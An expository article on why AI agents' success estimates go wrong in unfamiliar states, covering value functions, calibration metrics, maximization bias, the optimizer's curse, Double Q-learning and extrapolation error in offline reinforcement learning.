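# When an agent's estimate of its own success is wrong in unfamiliar states

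## Success estimates and unfamiliar states

An AI agent works through a task in steps, observing a situation, acting, and observing the result. A success estimate is a number for how well the agent will do, or has done. Many agents produce such estimates as they work, and so do many of the programs that grade them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who wants a coding agent to repair a fault in an authentication service. Before the agent writes any code, a second agent built on the same language model puts the chance of success at 72%. Partway through the work, the estimate is 78%. A reviewing agent then rates the finished patch 92% likely to be correct, but the patch fails.

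One failure does not show that 92% was a bad estimate, because about eight of every hundred patches with that rating should fail. To judge the estimate, we need to know what quantity it estimates and then compare many such estimates with the actual outcomes. This is hardest in situations the training data did not cover, because there are few past outcomes to check against. Most of the vocabulary for this topic comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

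### Values and the Bellman equation

A state is the agent's current situation, and an action is something it can do there. For a coding agent the state might be the contents of the repository plus a log of its work so far, and an action might be an edit or a run of the tests. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. After an action $a$ in state $s$, the environment pays a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

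$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Nobody knows the return until the run is over, so the theory works with its expectation. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the two standard definitions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{action } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\big].$$

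$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both are called value functions, and a trained model that approximates either is called a critic.

The value of a state is the reward the agent expects next plus the discounted value of wherever it lands. Written out, this is the Bellman equation:

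$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

Anyone who knows $P$ and $r$ can solve the Bellman equation as a system of linear equations, or by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to it. Chen and colleagues prove that each pass over all the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 falls below 0.01 within 44 passes.

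An agent seldom knows $P$. What it has is experience: it was in $s$, it received $r$, it landed in $s'$. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, uses each such step to adjust the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ itself contains an estimate, and training towards such a target is bootstrapping. The advantage, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, is that the agent can learn from unfinished runs. Suppose there is no reward yet, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, and the current estimates are $V(s) = 0.5$ and $V(s') = 0.9$. The new estimate for $s$ is 0.54, although nobody has yet seen a success or a failure. If 0.9 was wrong, part of the error has now moved back to $s$, and later updates will carry it to the states before $s$. The guarantee of shrinking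 errors assumes the true $P$ and $r$ for every state and action, and experience that misses some of them cannot supply that.

### When a value is a probability

Let the reward be 1 when a run ends in success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Every return is then 1 or 0, and its expectation is a probability:

$$V^\pi(s) = 1 \cdot \Pr{}_\pi(\text{success} \mid s) + 0 \cdot \Pr{}_\pi(\text{failure} \mid s) = \Pr{}_\pi(\text{success} \mid s).$$

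The Bellman equation now averages the chances of success, weighted by how likely the agent is to make each choice. If a coding agent has a 0.6 probability of choosing a repair that works half the time and a 0.4 probability of choosing one that works a quarter of the time, the value of its current state is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$.

With discounting, a state's value is no longer its probability of success. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) sets the value to 1 in a successful end state and 0 in a failed one, and multiplies by $\gamma$ at each step back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state from which success is certain but 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37. Without discounting, the Bellman equation may have several solutions, which Brun and Sun (2026) have to rule out by assumption in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. For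 example, if an agent rereads the same two files forever, the equation requires only that the two states have equal values, so 0.9 for both satisfies it, although the true value is 0. A limit on the number of steps removes the problem because every run then ends.

Success conditioning also works with partial credit. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that one can label a run with a return of 0.7 a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise, without changing the expected return.

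This puts quite different estimators on one scale. A critic trained on such rewards outputs a probability of success. A process reward model scores each step of a language model's partial solution. Its score is also a probability of success under the interpretation in *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), which treats it as the chance that a given language model will reach a correct answer by continuing from the steps so far. A self-forecast is a probability of success that a language model states for its own work, or for the work of an agent built on the same model.

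But the meaning of a success estimate depends on whether it is made before or after the work. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between estimating beforehand how often a model would solve a problem across all the attempts it might make and estimating afterwards whether a particular answer is right. If 6 of 16 attempts succeed, 0.375 is a good forecast beforehand but a poor estimate for any single attempt afterwards, since each has either worked or not. The reviewer's 92% was an estimate of the second kind. The patch was already wrong, so the number reflected only what the reviewer had failed to find out.

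Each success estimate applies to a particular policy. A half-finished patch might have a value of 0.8 for one agent and 0.3 for a weaker one, even if every file is identical. Park and colleagues note that a process reward model does not receive as input which language model will continue the work or what method it will use, although the chance of success depends on both. Training also changes the policy, so an estimate that was right last week can be wrong today, even in a familiar state.

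### What makes a state unfamiliar

In machine learning, unfamiliar data is usually called "out of distribution", a term with several senses. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it whenever the joint distribution of inputs and targets differs between training and use. This includes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the target does not, and semantic shift, in which that relation changes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that most detection work is about finding new classes of object, but recommends applying the term to the inputs for agents built for a single environment, such as game players. The input to a success estimate is a state, sometimes with an action, so a state is unfamiliar here when the training data did not cover it. A change of policy is a separate problem because it alters the correct estimate in a state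 the data did cover.

In a small environment, one can check whether the data cover a state by counting how often they contain each action in that state. A coding agent almost never sees the same repository and the same log twice, so by this count nearly every state would be unfamiliar. It is more useful to say that the data cover a state if they contain states similar enough, in the respects that determine the outcome, to constrain the estimate. This criterion is vaguer, and it makes coverage a matter of degree.

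The simplest case is a state unlike any in the data. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways an agent can end up in one. It can take an unreliable action, start there, arrive by chance, or face a changed environment. Long tasks make this worse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers an agent that learns to copy recorded behaviour and then runs for $H$ steps. At each step it may leave the recorded states, and from then on nothing bounds its error rate, so leaving once can lead to up to $H$ further mistakes. Because this can happen at any of the $H$ steps, the bound on total error grows as $H^2$. The bound grows only as $H$ if the training data come from the states the agent itself visits. Making a task ten times as long therefore multiplies the first bound by a hundred and the second by ten.

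A familiar state with an untried action is harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues draw a junction with three roads, where the recorded driver nearly always takes the top road, occasionally the bottom one, and never the middle one. The junction appears often in the data, so $V$ for the recorded driver is well supported there, but $Q$ for the middle road has no support. A definition of coverage based only on states would miss this gap, so coverage has to apply to pairs of state and action. An action that is common elsewhere is still not covered in this state unless the data show it being taken here. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* that research had concentrated on untried actions and paid too little attention to unfamiliar states.

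A state can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar elements in a new way. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines this shift as one in which each attribute occurs in training, but some combinations in the test do not. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. Every object, container and button appeared in training. With 4 of the 64 combinations in the training set, the robot succeeded on 0.83% of its attempts at the unseen ones. Its success rate rose to 23.93% with 8 combinations and 82.29% with 16, although the total number of demonstrations was the same each time. The loss on combinations from the training set hardly changed (0.0065 to 0.0067), so a developer who watched only that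 loss would have missed the large differences in success on unseen combinations.

A new combination of elements may still be familiar to a policy if its training data covered the interactions that determine the right movement. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on 16 of 64 tasks, chosen so that every pair of elements occurred once, which covered those interactions. Its success rate on the other 48 tasks was 78.2%, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. These figures are the policy's success rates, not errors in a success estimate, but a critic trained on the same recordings would have the same gaps to fill.

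### Three kinds of error and how to measure them

If an agent's true chances of success on three tasks are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, estimates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 are noisy. Another training run might give 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and the average over many runs would be close to the truth. Estimates of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 keep the tasks in the right order but are systematically too high, and averaging over runs does not remove this error. Estimates of 0.5 for all three are right on average across the tasks but do not distinguish a likely success from a likely failure.

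In practice nobody sees the true chances, only successes and failures. This is why, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out, work on estimation usually splits error into bias and variance, while work on forecasts splits it into miscalibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the problem itself. Let $p_i$ be the estimate for task $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The estimates are calibrated if $\Pr(c = 1 \mid p) = p$, so that 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ estimates into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and averages the gap between the mean estimate and the success rate in each:

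$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean estimate}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher estimates than failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn success has a higher estimate than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting as half a win. Random estimates score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

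Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 60. Forecaster A gives every task a 60% chance of success. Forecaster B gives 90% to every task the agent succeeds at and 70% to every task it fails. Forecaster C gives 90% to 50 tasks, and the agent succeeds at 45 of them. It gives 30% to the other 50, and the agent succeeds at 15.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
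| B: 90% or 70%, perfect order | 0.34 | 0.202 | 1.00 |
| C: 90% or 30%, calibrated | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated and useless for deciding which patch to check. The Brier score catches this, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the reason. If a share $w_k$ of the tasks gets the estimate $p_k$, and a fraction $q_k$ of those succeed, their mean squared error is $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1 - q_k)$. Summing over all groups, with $\bar{y}$ for the overall success rate, gives

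$$\text{Brier} = \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y}) + \text{penalty} - \text{credit}.$$

The first term depends only on the tasks. The penalty for miscalibration is the average of $(p_k - q_k)^2$ over the groups, each weighted by its share $w_k$. The credit for sorting tasks into groups with different success rates is the average of $(q_k - \bar{y})^2$ with the same weights. A's penalty and credit are both zero, which leaves only the first term, 0.24. C's credit is 0.09.

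B's poor calibration is easier to repair than weak discrimination. With enough recorded outcomes, anyone can rescale its estimates, and a rescaling that preserves their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found a milder case of poor calibration in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, where models judged biological hypotheses, half of them supported by experiment. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Weak discrimination can force a model to withhold many correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

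A good average can also hide a group of cases where the estimates are bad. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 over all its Portuguese test items and 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of that gap is an artefact, since ECE comes out too high in small samples, but an average can also hide bad estimates on a few unfamiliar tasks when they are mixed with many familiar ones.

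Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier on two biological domains and tested it on an unfamiliar third. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. The calibration may have carried over partly because every domain had the same 50% rate of true hypotheses, so a model that had learned the right average in two domains already had it for the third. But when a coding agent moves to a harder repository, its success rate falls, and its estimates become too high if they stay the same.

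## Overestimation caused by choosing the highest estimate

An agent usually estimates values to choose between actions, and choosing the highest estimate introduces an error. If each estimate is right on average but somewhat noisy, noise has probably raised the highest one, so an agent that relies on it will expect too much. This upward error, called maximization bias, can occur even in a state the agent knows well.

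Let $q_a$ be the true value of action $a$ and $\hat q_a$ an unbiased estimate of it, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat q_a] = q_a$. Let $b$ be the action that is truly best. The highest estimate can never be lower than the estimate for $b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat q_a\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat q_b] \;=\; q_b \;=\; \max_a q_a.$$

The inequality is strict if another action sometimes gets a higher estimate than $b$. The agent then also sometimes picks a worse action, which widens the gap between what it expects and what it gets. Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* that the estimate for the chosen action is on average at least as high as that action's true value.

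Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 1.54 on average, and it will fall below 0 only if all ten do, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), in a table that Ben-Haim reproduces, gives averages of 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. These averages are proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If a coding agent considers ten repair plans that each have a 50% chance of working, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best-looking plan will have an estimate of about 65% on average but will still work only half the time. An agent that keeps revising one patch until its estimate is high enough makes a similar selection among successive versions.

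The bias shrinks slowly as the options differ more in value. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same noise as before, the 2006 paper put the average disappointment at 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, even though the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. Errors that all the estimates share do not add to the bias, because they don't change the ranking. If the agent overrates all ten plans by 10 points, its estimates are wrong, but choosing the highest adds no further error.

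### How bootstrapping carries the error backwards

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, tries to learn the value of each action on the assumption that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. When action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Every target therefore contains the highest of several noisy estimates. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this adds if $n$ actions have the same true value and their errors are independent and uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest of $n$ uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages $n/(n+1)$. Stretching that interval to run from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ gives an average largest error of

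$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

and the target is too high by $\gamma c$. If the actions differ in value the excess is smaller, and it vanishes when the best action stands so far above the rest that the errors cannot change the order. Thrun and Schwartz expected large excesses in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and small ones in games with few good moves.

Bootstrapping carries this excess back to earlier states, where another maximum adds more. Take a path to a goal with a reward of 1. If every update adds the full excess, the estimate for the action $k$ steps before the last one is

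$$\gamma^k + c\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^k).$$

With five actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, $c$ is about 0.067. The estimate is 1.01 one step before the last, where the true value is 0.95, and 1.17 twenty steps before the last, where the true value is 0.36. The estimates rise with distance from the goal, so they don't guide the agent towards it. This happens whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$, which is about 0.94 here.

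That is a worst case, but Thrun and Schwartz saw failures of this kind in a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle. With their best-performing approximator, learning failed completely once $\gamma$ reached 0.98. One of their neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

Errors this large can occur even with plenty of data. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) applied Q-learning to roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 trials, each of which updated all 171 actions, the algorithm valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Each bet returns the player to the same state, so the inflated maximum was included in each new round of targets. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced the values to about $9.60. Q-learning converges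 to the right values in the limit, but 100,000 tries of every action were far from enough.

### Separating the choice from the evaluation

The bias arises because the same lucky error gets an action chosen and then inflates its value. van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning, which uses separate estimates for the two jobs. It keeps two value functions, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and after each step of experience it picks one at random to update. If it picks $Q^A$, it finds the action $a^*$ with the highest $Q^A$ in the next state, looks up the value of $a^*$ in $Q^B$, and moves $Q^A(s,a)$ towards

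$$r + \gamma\, Q^B(s', a^*).$$

The roles are reversed for $Q^B$. Since the two functions learn from different samples, an error that makes $a^*$ look good in $Q^A$ is usually absent from $Q^B$.

Independent evaluation gives an unbiased value for the chosen action, but that action may not be the best one, so double Q-learning can underestimate the maximum value. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0 and $Q^A$ picks the better one 80% of the time, the evaluation averages 0.8 instead of the true maximum of 1. This underestimation hardly mattered in roulette because nearly all the bets were equally bad.

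DQN, a version of Q-learning for neural networks, learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. To keep its targets stable, it computes them with an older copy of its network, the target network, which it updates at intervals. In the original DQN, the target network both chooses the next action and evaluates it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) introduced Double DQN, which changes only this step by having the current network choose the action and the target network evaluate it.

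"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" proves that choosing the highest estimate can cause overestimation even when the errors aren't random. Suppose $m$ actions have the same true value, their errors add up to zero, and the mean squared error is $C$. The highest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With ten actions and $C = 1$, that is at least a third. The paper illustrates this by fitting polynomials to exact, noise-free values of ten equally good actions, using a different set of sampled states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but was further off in the unfamiliar states between them, which increased the overestimation.

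DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply, which is good evidence that overestimation did harm there. But overestimation does not always do harm, because an error that is the same for every action does not affect which one the agent chooses. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its return, and in Centipede, switching to Double DQN lowered the score from 63% to 21%.

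A robot that sets the force on each joint has infinitely many possible actions, so it cannot compare them one by one. Actor-critic methods instead train one network, the critic, to estimate the value of actions, and another, the actor, to output actions with high estimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves under some assumptions that gradually adjusting the actor toward higher estimates also causes overestimation. The paper also reports overestimation in two simulated walking robots, based on comparing the critic's estimates with the returns from actual runs. Double DQN's remedy helped little because the actor changed so slowly that the current critic and its older copy were nearly the same.

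Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics from different starting weights. To compute a target, it takes the action that an older copy of the actor proposes for the next state, adds a little noise to get $\tilde a$, and uses the lower of the two critics' values:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s', \tilde a).$$

Here each $Q_i$ is an older copy of a critic, and both current critics learn from the same target $y$. The minimum is biased downward, unlike the maximum. For two independent, unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one averages 0.56 below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred this error because an actor avoids actions with low values, so an underestimate spreads less than an overestimate.

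The effect of taking the minimum depends on the task. The table gives average returns for four simulated robots, with the full algorithm and with the minimum removed.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) re-examined the Atari results in *Deep Double Q-learning* and found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 games, because the target network is an earlier copy of the network it is supposed to check and shares many of its errors. They instead trained two value functions, each with its own loss, on top of shared layers. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and improved the score in 47.

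Making the two value functions more separate lowered the estimates further but did not improve play. Two entirely separate networks often underestimated, and their aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the version with shared layers. Also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and substantially hurt performance. Value functions that share nothing make more independent errors, but each has less experience to learn from.

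### The optimizer's curse and the Bayesian reply

The same bias affects people who compare investment projects or research programmes, even without bootstrapping. Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse. A decision maker who always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate on average, even if the analysts' estimates are unbiased.

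Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before the analysis. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $x$ has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The posterior mean, which is the expected true value given the estimate, is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m).$$

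This pulls every estimate towards $m$, and pulls noisier ones further. With $m = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, an estimate of 3 with a noise of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with a noise of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the order reverses. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the same project still has the highest estimate, and only the size of that estimate changes.

Shrinking removes the disappointment because it replaces each unbiased estimate with a posterior mean. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated estimates of the same true value, while a posterior mean is right on average over the true values that could lie behind a given set of estimates. The posterior mean's property extends calibration from probabilities to values in general. The choice depends only on the estimates, which the posterior mean already takes into account, so choosing the highest adds no bias. For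 ten projects with $m = 0$ and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the highest raw estimate averages 2.18, but the chosen project is worth 1.09 on average. Shrinking halves the estimate, so its average is also 1.09.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that the prior describes the projects at hand. Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker may have no way of knowing the distributions. Suppose the decision maker keeps the prior from the last example after conditions have worsened, so that true values now average −2. The highest raw estimate averages 0.18, and shrinking turns it into 0.09. The chosen project is worth −0.91 on average, so the disappointment is 1.00, compared with 1.09 without shrinking. If the average had fallen by more than 2.18, shrinking towards the old mean would have made the disappointment worse. A coding agent that moves to a harder repository has the same problem.

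One answer is to learn the prior from the estimates. In the example, ten estimates that average about −2 are strong evidence against a prior mean of 0. This is hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the earlier paper, identifies it as Smith and Winkler's method. The prior need not be exact to be useful. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that its method is less biased than existing ones in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, even when the modelling assumptions are substantially violated. But a prior learned from a group of options helps only with options that resemble the group, and in an unfamiliar state the agent does not know whether its options do.

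Unfamiliarity also worsens the bias from choosing the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent has tried nine of them so often that the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the tenth is equally well known, the highest estimate averages 0.15. If the tenth's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average rises to 0.48, and the agent picks the tenth action 44% of the time. Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024), in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces*, describe the same mixture of small and large errors when an agent learns from fixed data that lack some actions. Shrinkage would discount the tenth estimate if the agent knew how noisy it was. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) suggested a cruder remedy, which was to make the approximator predict low values where data are sparse and accept some underestimation.

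## Errors about actions the data never shows

Noise in a value estimate usually shrinks as an agent gathers experience. But if nobody took an action in a given state, more data of the same kind will not reveal that action's value there. This problem matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions for itself. Researchers use this approach where trial and error is risky or expensive, as with robots or patients.

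Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a critic gives to pairs of state and action missing from the data. The error enters training through the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' = \pi(s').$$

The dataset supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$. The next action $a'$ comes from the policy $\pi$ that the agent is learning, and the dataset may contain no example of $a'$ in $s'$. The critic still outputs a value for that pair, and that value becomes part of the target.

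The simplest cause of these errors is missing data. The estimate then depends on how similar the nearest recorded state-action pairs are and how the network extrapolates from them, so it can be arbitrarily bad. Even when some data exist, a mismatch between the data and the policy can cause errors. Training minimizes the average error over the dataset, so common pairs count for more than rare ones. If 990 of 1,000 recorded steps in a state show one action and 10 show another, the network mainly fits the common action, even if the policy being evaluated always takes the rare one. Giving rare steps more weight helps only if the dataset contains some. Fujimoto and colleagues add chance as a third cause. A repair that works half the time has a one in eight probability of working in all of its first three trials, and a critic trained on those trials will learn that it always works.

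In an environment small enough to list every state, the error has an exact form. Let $p$ be the true transition probabilities, $\hat p$ the frequencies in the data, and $\hat Q$ the value of the policy computed from those frequencies. The error $\epsilon = Q^\pi - \hat Q$ then satisfies

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')\Big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a').$$

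The first sum is the error that arises at this step, and the second is the error inherited from later steps. If the environment has no randomness, a single record of a state-action pair gives its transition exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in this case the data give the right value for a policy, whatever the rewards, only if they include every pair the policy reaches.

A critic's values can be correct for every recorded state-action pair and still lead the agent to choose badly. In an example from the same paper, action $a_1$ in state $s_0$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_1$, and action $a_0$ in $s_1$ gives no reward and leads back to $s_0$. The data contain only these two steps, which are optimal. An older method values an action by averaging over recorded uses of the same action in similar states. With one record per action, it gives each action the same value in every state.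 For $\gamma = 0.9$, these values are 5.26 for $a_1$ and 4.74 for $a_0$, and both are correct for the recorded steps. But because $a_1$ has the higher value, the agent will also choose it in $s_1$, where it gives no reward and was never tried in the data.

### The feedback loop with bootstrapping

An error about an untried action can spread to the actions in the data. Take a state where every action pays 0 and leads back to the same state, so that all true values are 0. The data contain only action $a$. The network's outputs for $a$ and for an untried action $b$ rise and fall together, with $b$ always 0.1 higher. Q-learning then trains $Q(a)$ towards

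$$0 + 0.99 \max\{Q(a), Q(b)\} = 0.99\,\big(Q(a) + 0.1\big).$$

If $Q(a)$ starts at 0 and is set to its target at each update, its first values are 0.099, 0.197 and 0.294. It reaches about 6.3 after 100 updates and converges to 9.9, the solution of $Q(a) = 0.99\,(Q(a) + 0.1)$. An error of 0.1 about $b$ has caused an error of 9.9 about $a$, the only action in the data.

A downward error would not do this damage. If the estimate for $b$ were always 0.1 lower than the estimate for $a$, the maximum would be the estimate for $a$, and $Q(a)$ would stay at 0. The loop therefore selects upward errors, just as choosing the highest of several noisy estimates does.

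In the example, the error is bounded because the gap between $b$ and $a$ stays constant. If the network values $b$ 2% above $a$, each update multiplies $Q(a)$ by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$. Starting from 1, $Q(a)$ passes 17,000 within 1,000 updates. It grows without limit whenever the ratio of $b$'s estimate to $a$'s stays above $1/\gamma$. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, prove that a small neural network trained by gradient descent can diverge in this way even if the data contain every step of the best path. Their proof constructs a single case, so it does not show how often this happens.

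One set of experiments suggests that, in offline learning, overestimation comes more from using untried actions in the critic's targets than from maximization bias. Double DQN, designed to reduce that bias, still overestimated severely when it learned from fixed Atari data, and the overestimation grew as the dataset shrank. A critic that estimated only the value of the recorded behaviour, and so never used untried actions in its targets, overestimated far less.

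More data of the same kind may not stop the loop. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* reproduces an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2019) in which an actor-critic algorithm learned to control a simulated running robot from fixed data. The algorithm's return rose at first and then fell sharply during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, even though it looks like overfitting.

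### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much harm extrapolation error does in practice. They used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent acted and collected data, and a second agent with the same algorithm learned from the data without acting. They ran three versions of the test, each with five random seeds:

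| Test | What the second agent learned from |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps of the first agent's training, with heavy random noise (scale 0.5) in its actions |
| Concurrent | The same data as the first agent, at the same time, over 1 million steps with less noise (scale 0.1) |
| Imitation | 1 million steps by a fully trained expert |

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests. The concurrent test is the most informative because the agents differed greatly in every trial despite using the same algorithm and data. The second agent's value estimates diverged, while the first agent's stayed stable. In the imitation test, the second agent soon began to prefer actions the expert did not take, and it failed to learn the task.

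The same algorithm succeeded with far less data when the data covered the possible actions well. In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, it learned from only 5,000 steps of random movement, which covered the possible actions better than a million expert steps did in the Hopper task.

The acting agent in the concurrent test also makes extrapolation errors, but it acts on them. In the worked example, an agent that overrates $b$ will choose $b$, receive 0 and return to the same state. The data now contain $b$, so both values move towards 0.99 times the higher of the two and shrink towards 0. Acting on an overestimate therefore produces the data that correct it. An underestimate can last longer, because correcting it requires the agent to try an action that looks bad. An agent with a fixed dataset selects $b$ only when it computes its targets, so no observation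 contradicts the value.

Correcting errors by acting takes time, and the agent fails along the way. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave a critic a larger learned description of each state and action. The critic's estimates for a simulated four-legged robot then jumped occasionally, even though the agent was acting throughout, and the agent's returns dropped when this happened. Limiting the values used in the targets to the range of the critic's estimates for recorded state-action pairs kept the estimates stable until experience could correct them.

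### Experiments on passive learning

The concurrent test resembles a 1963 psychology experiment in which Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to 57 Atari games. An active and a passive Double DQN agent started with different random weights and trained on identical batches of data in the same order, but only the active agent's play produced the data.

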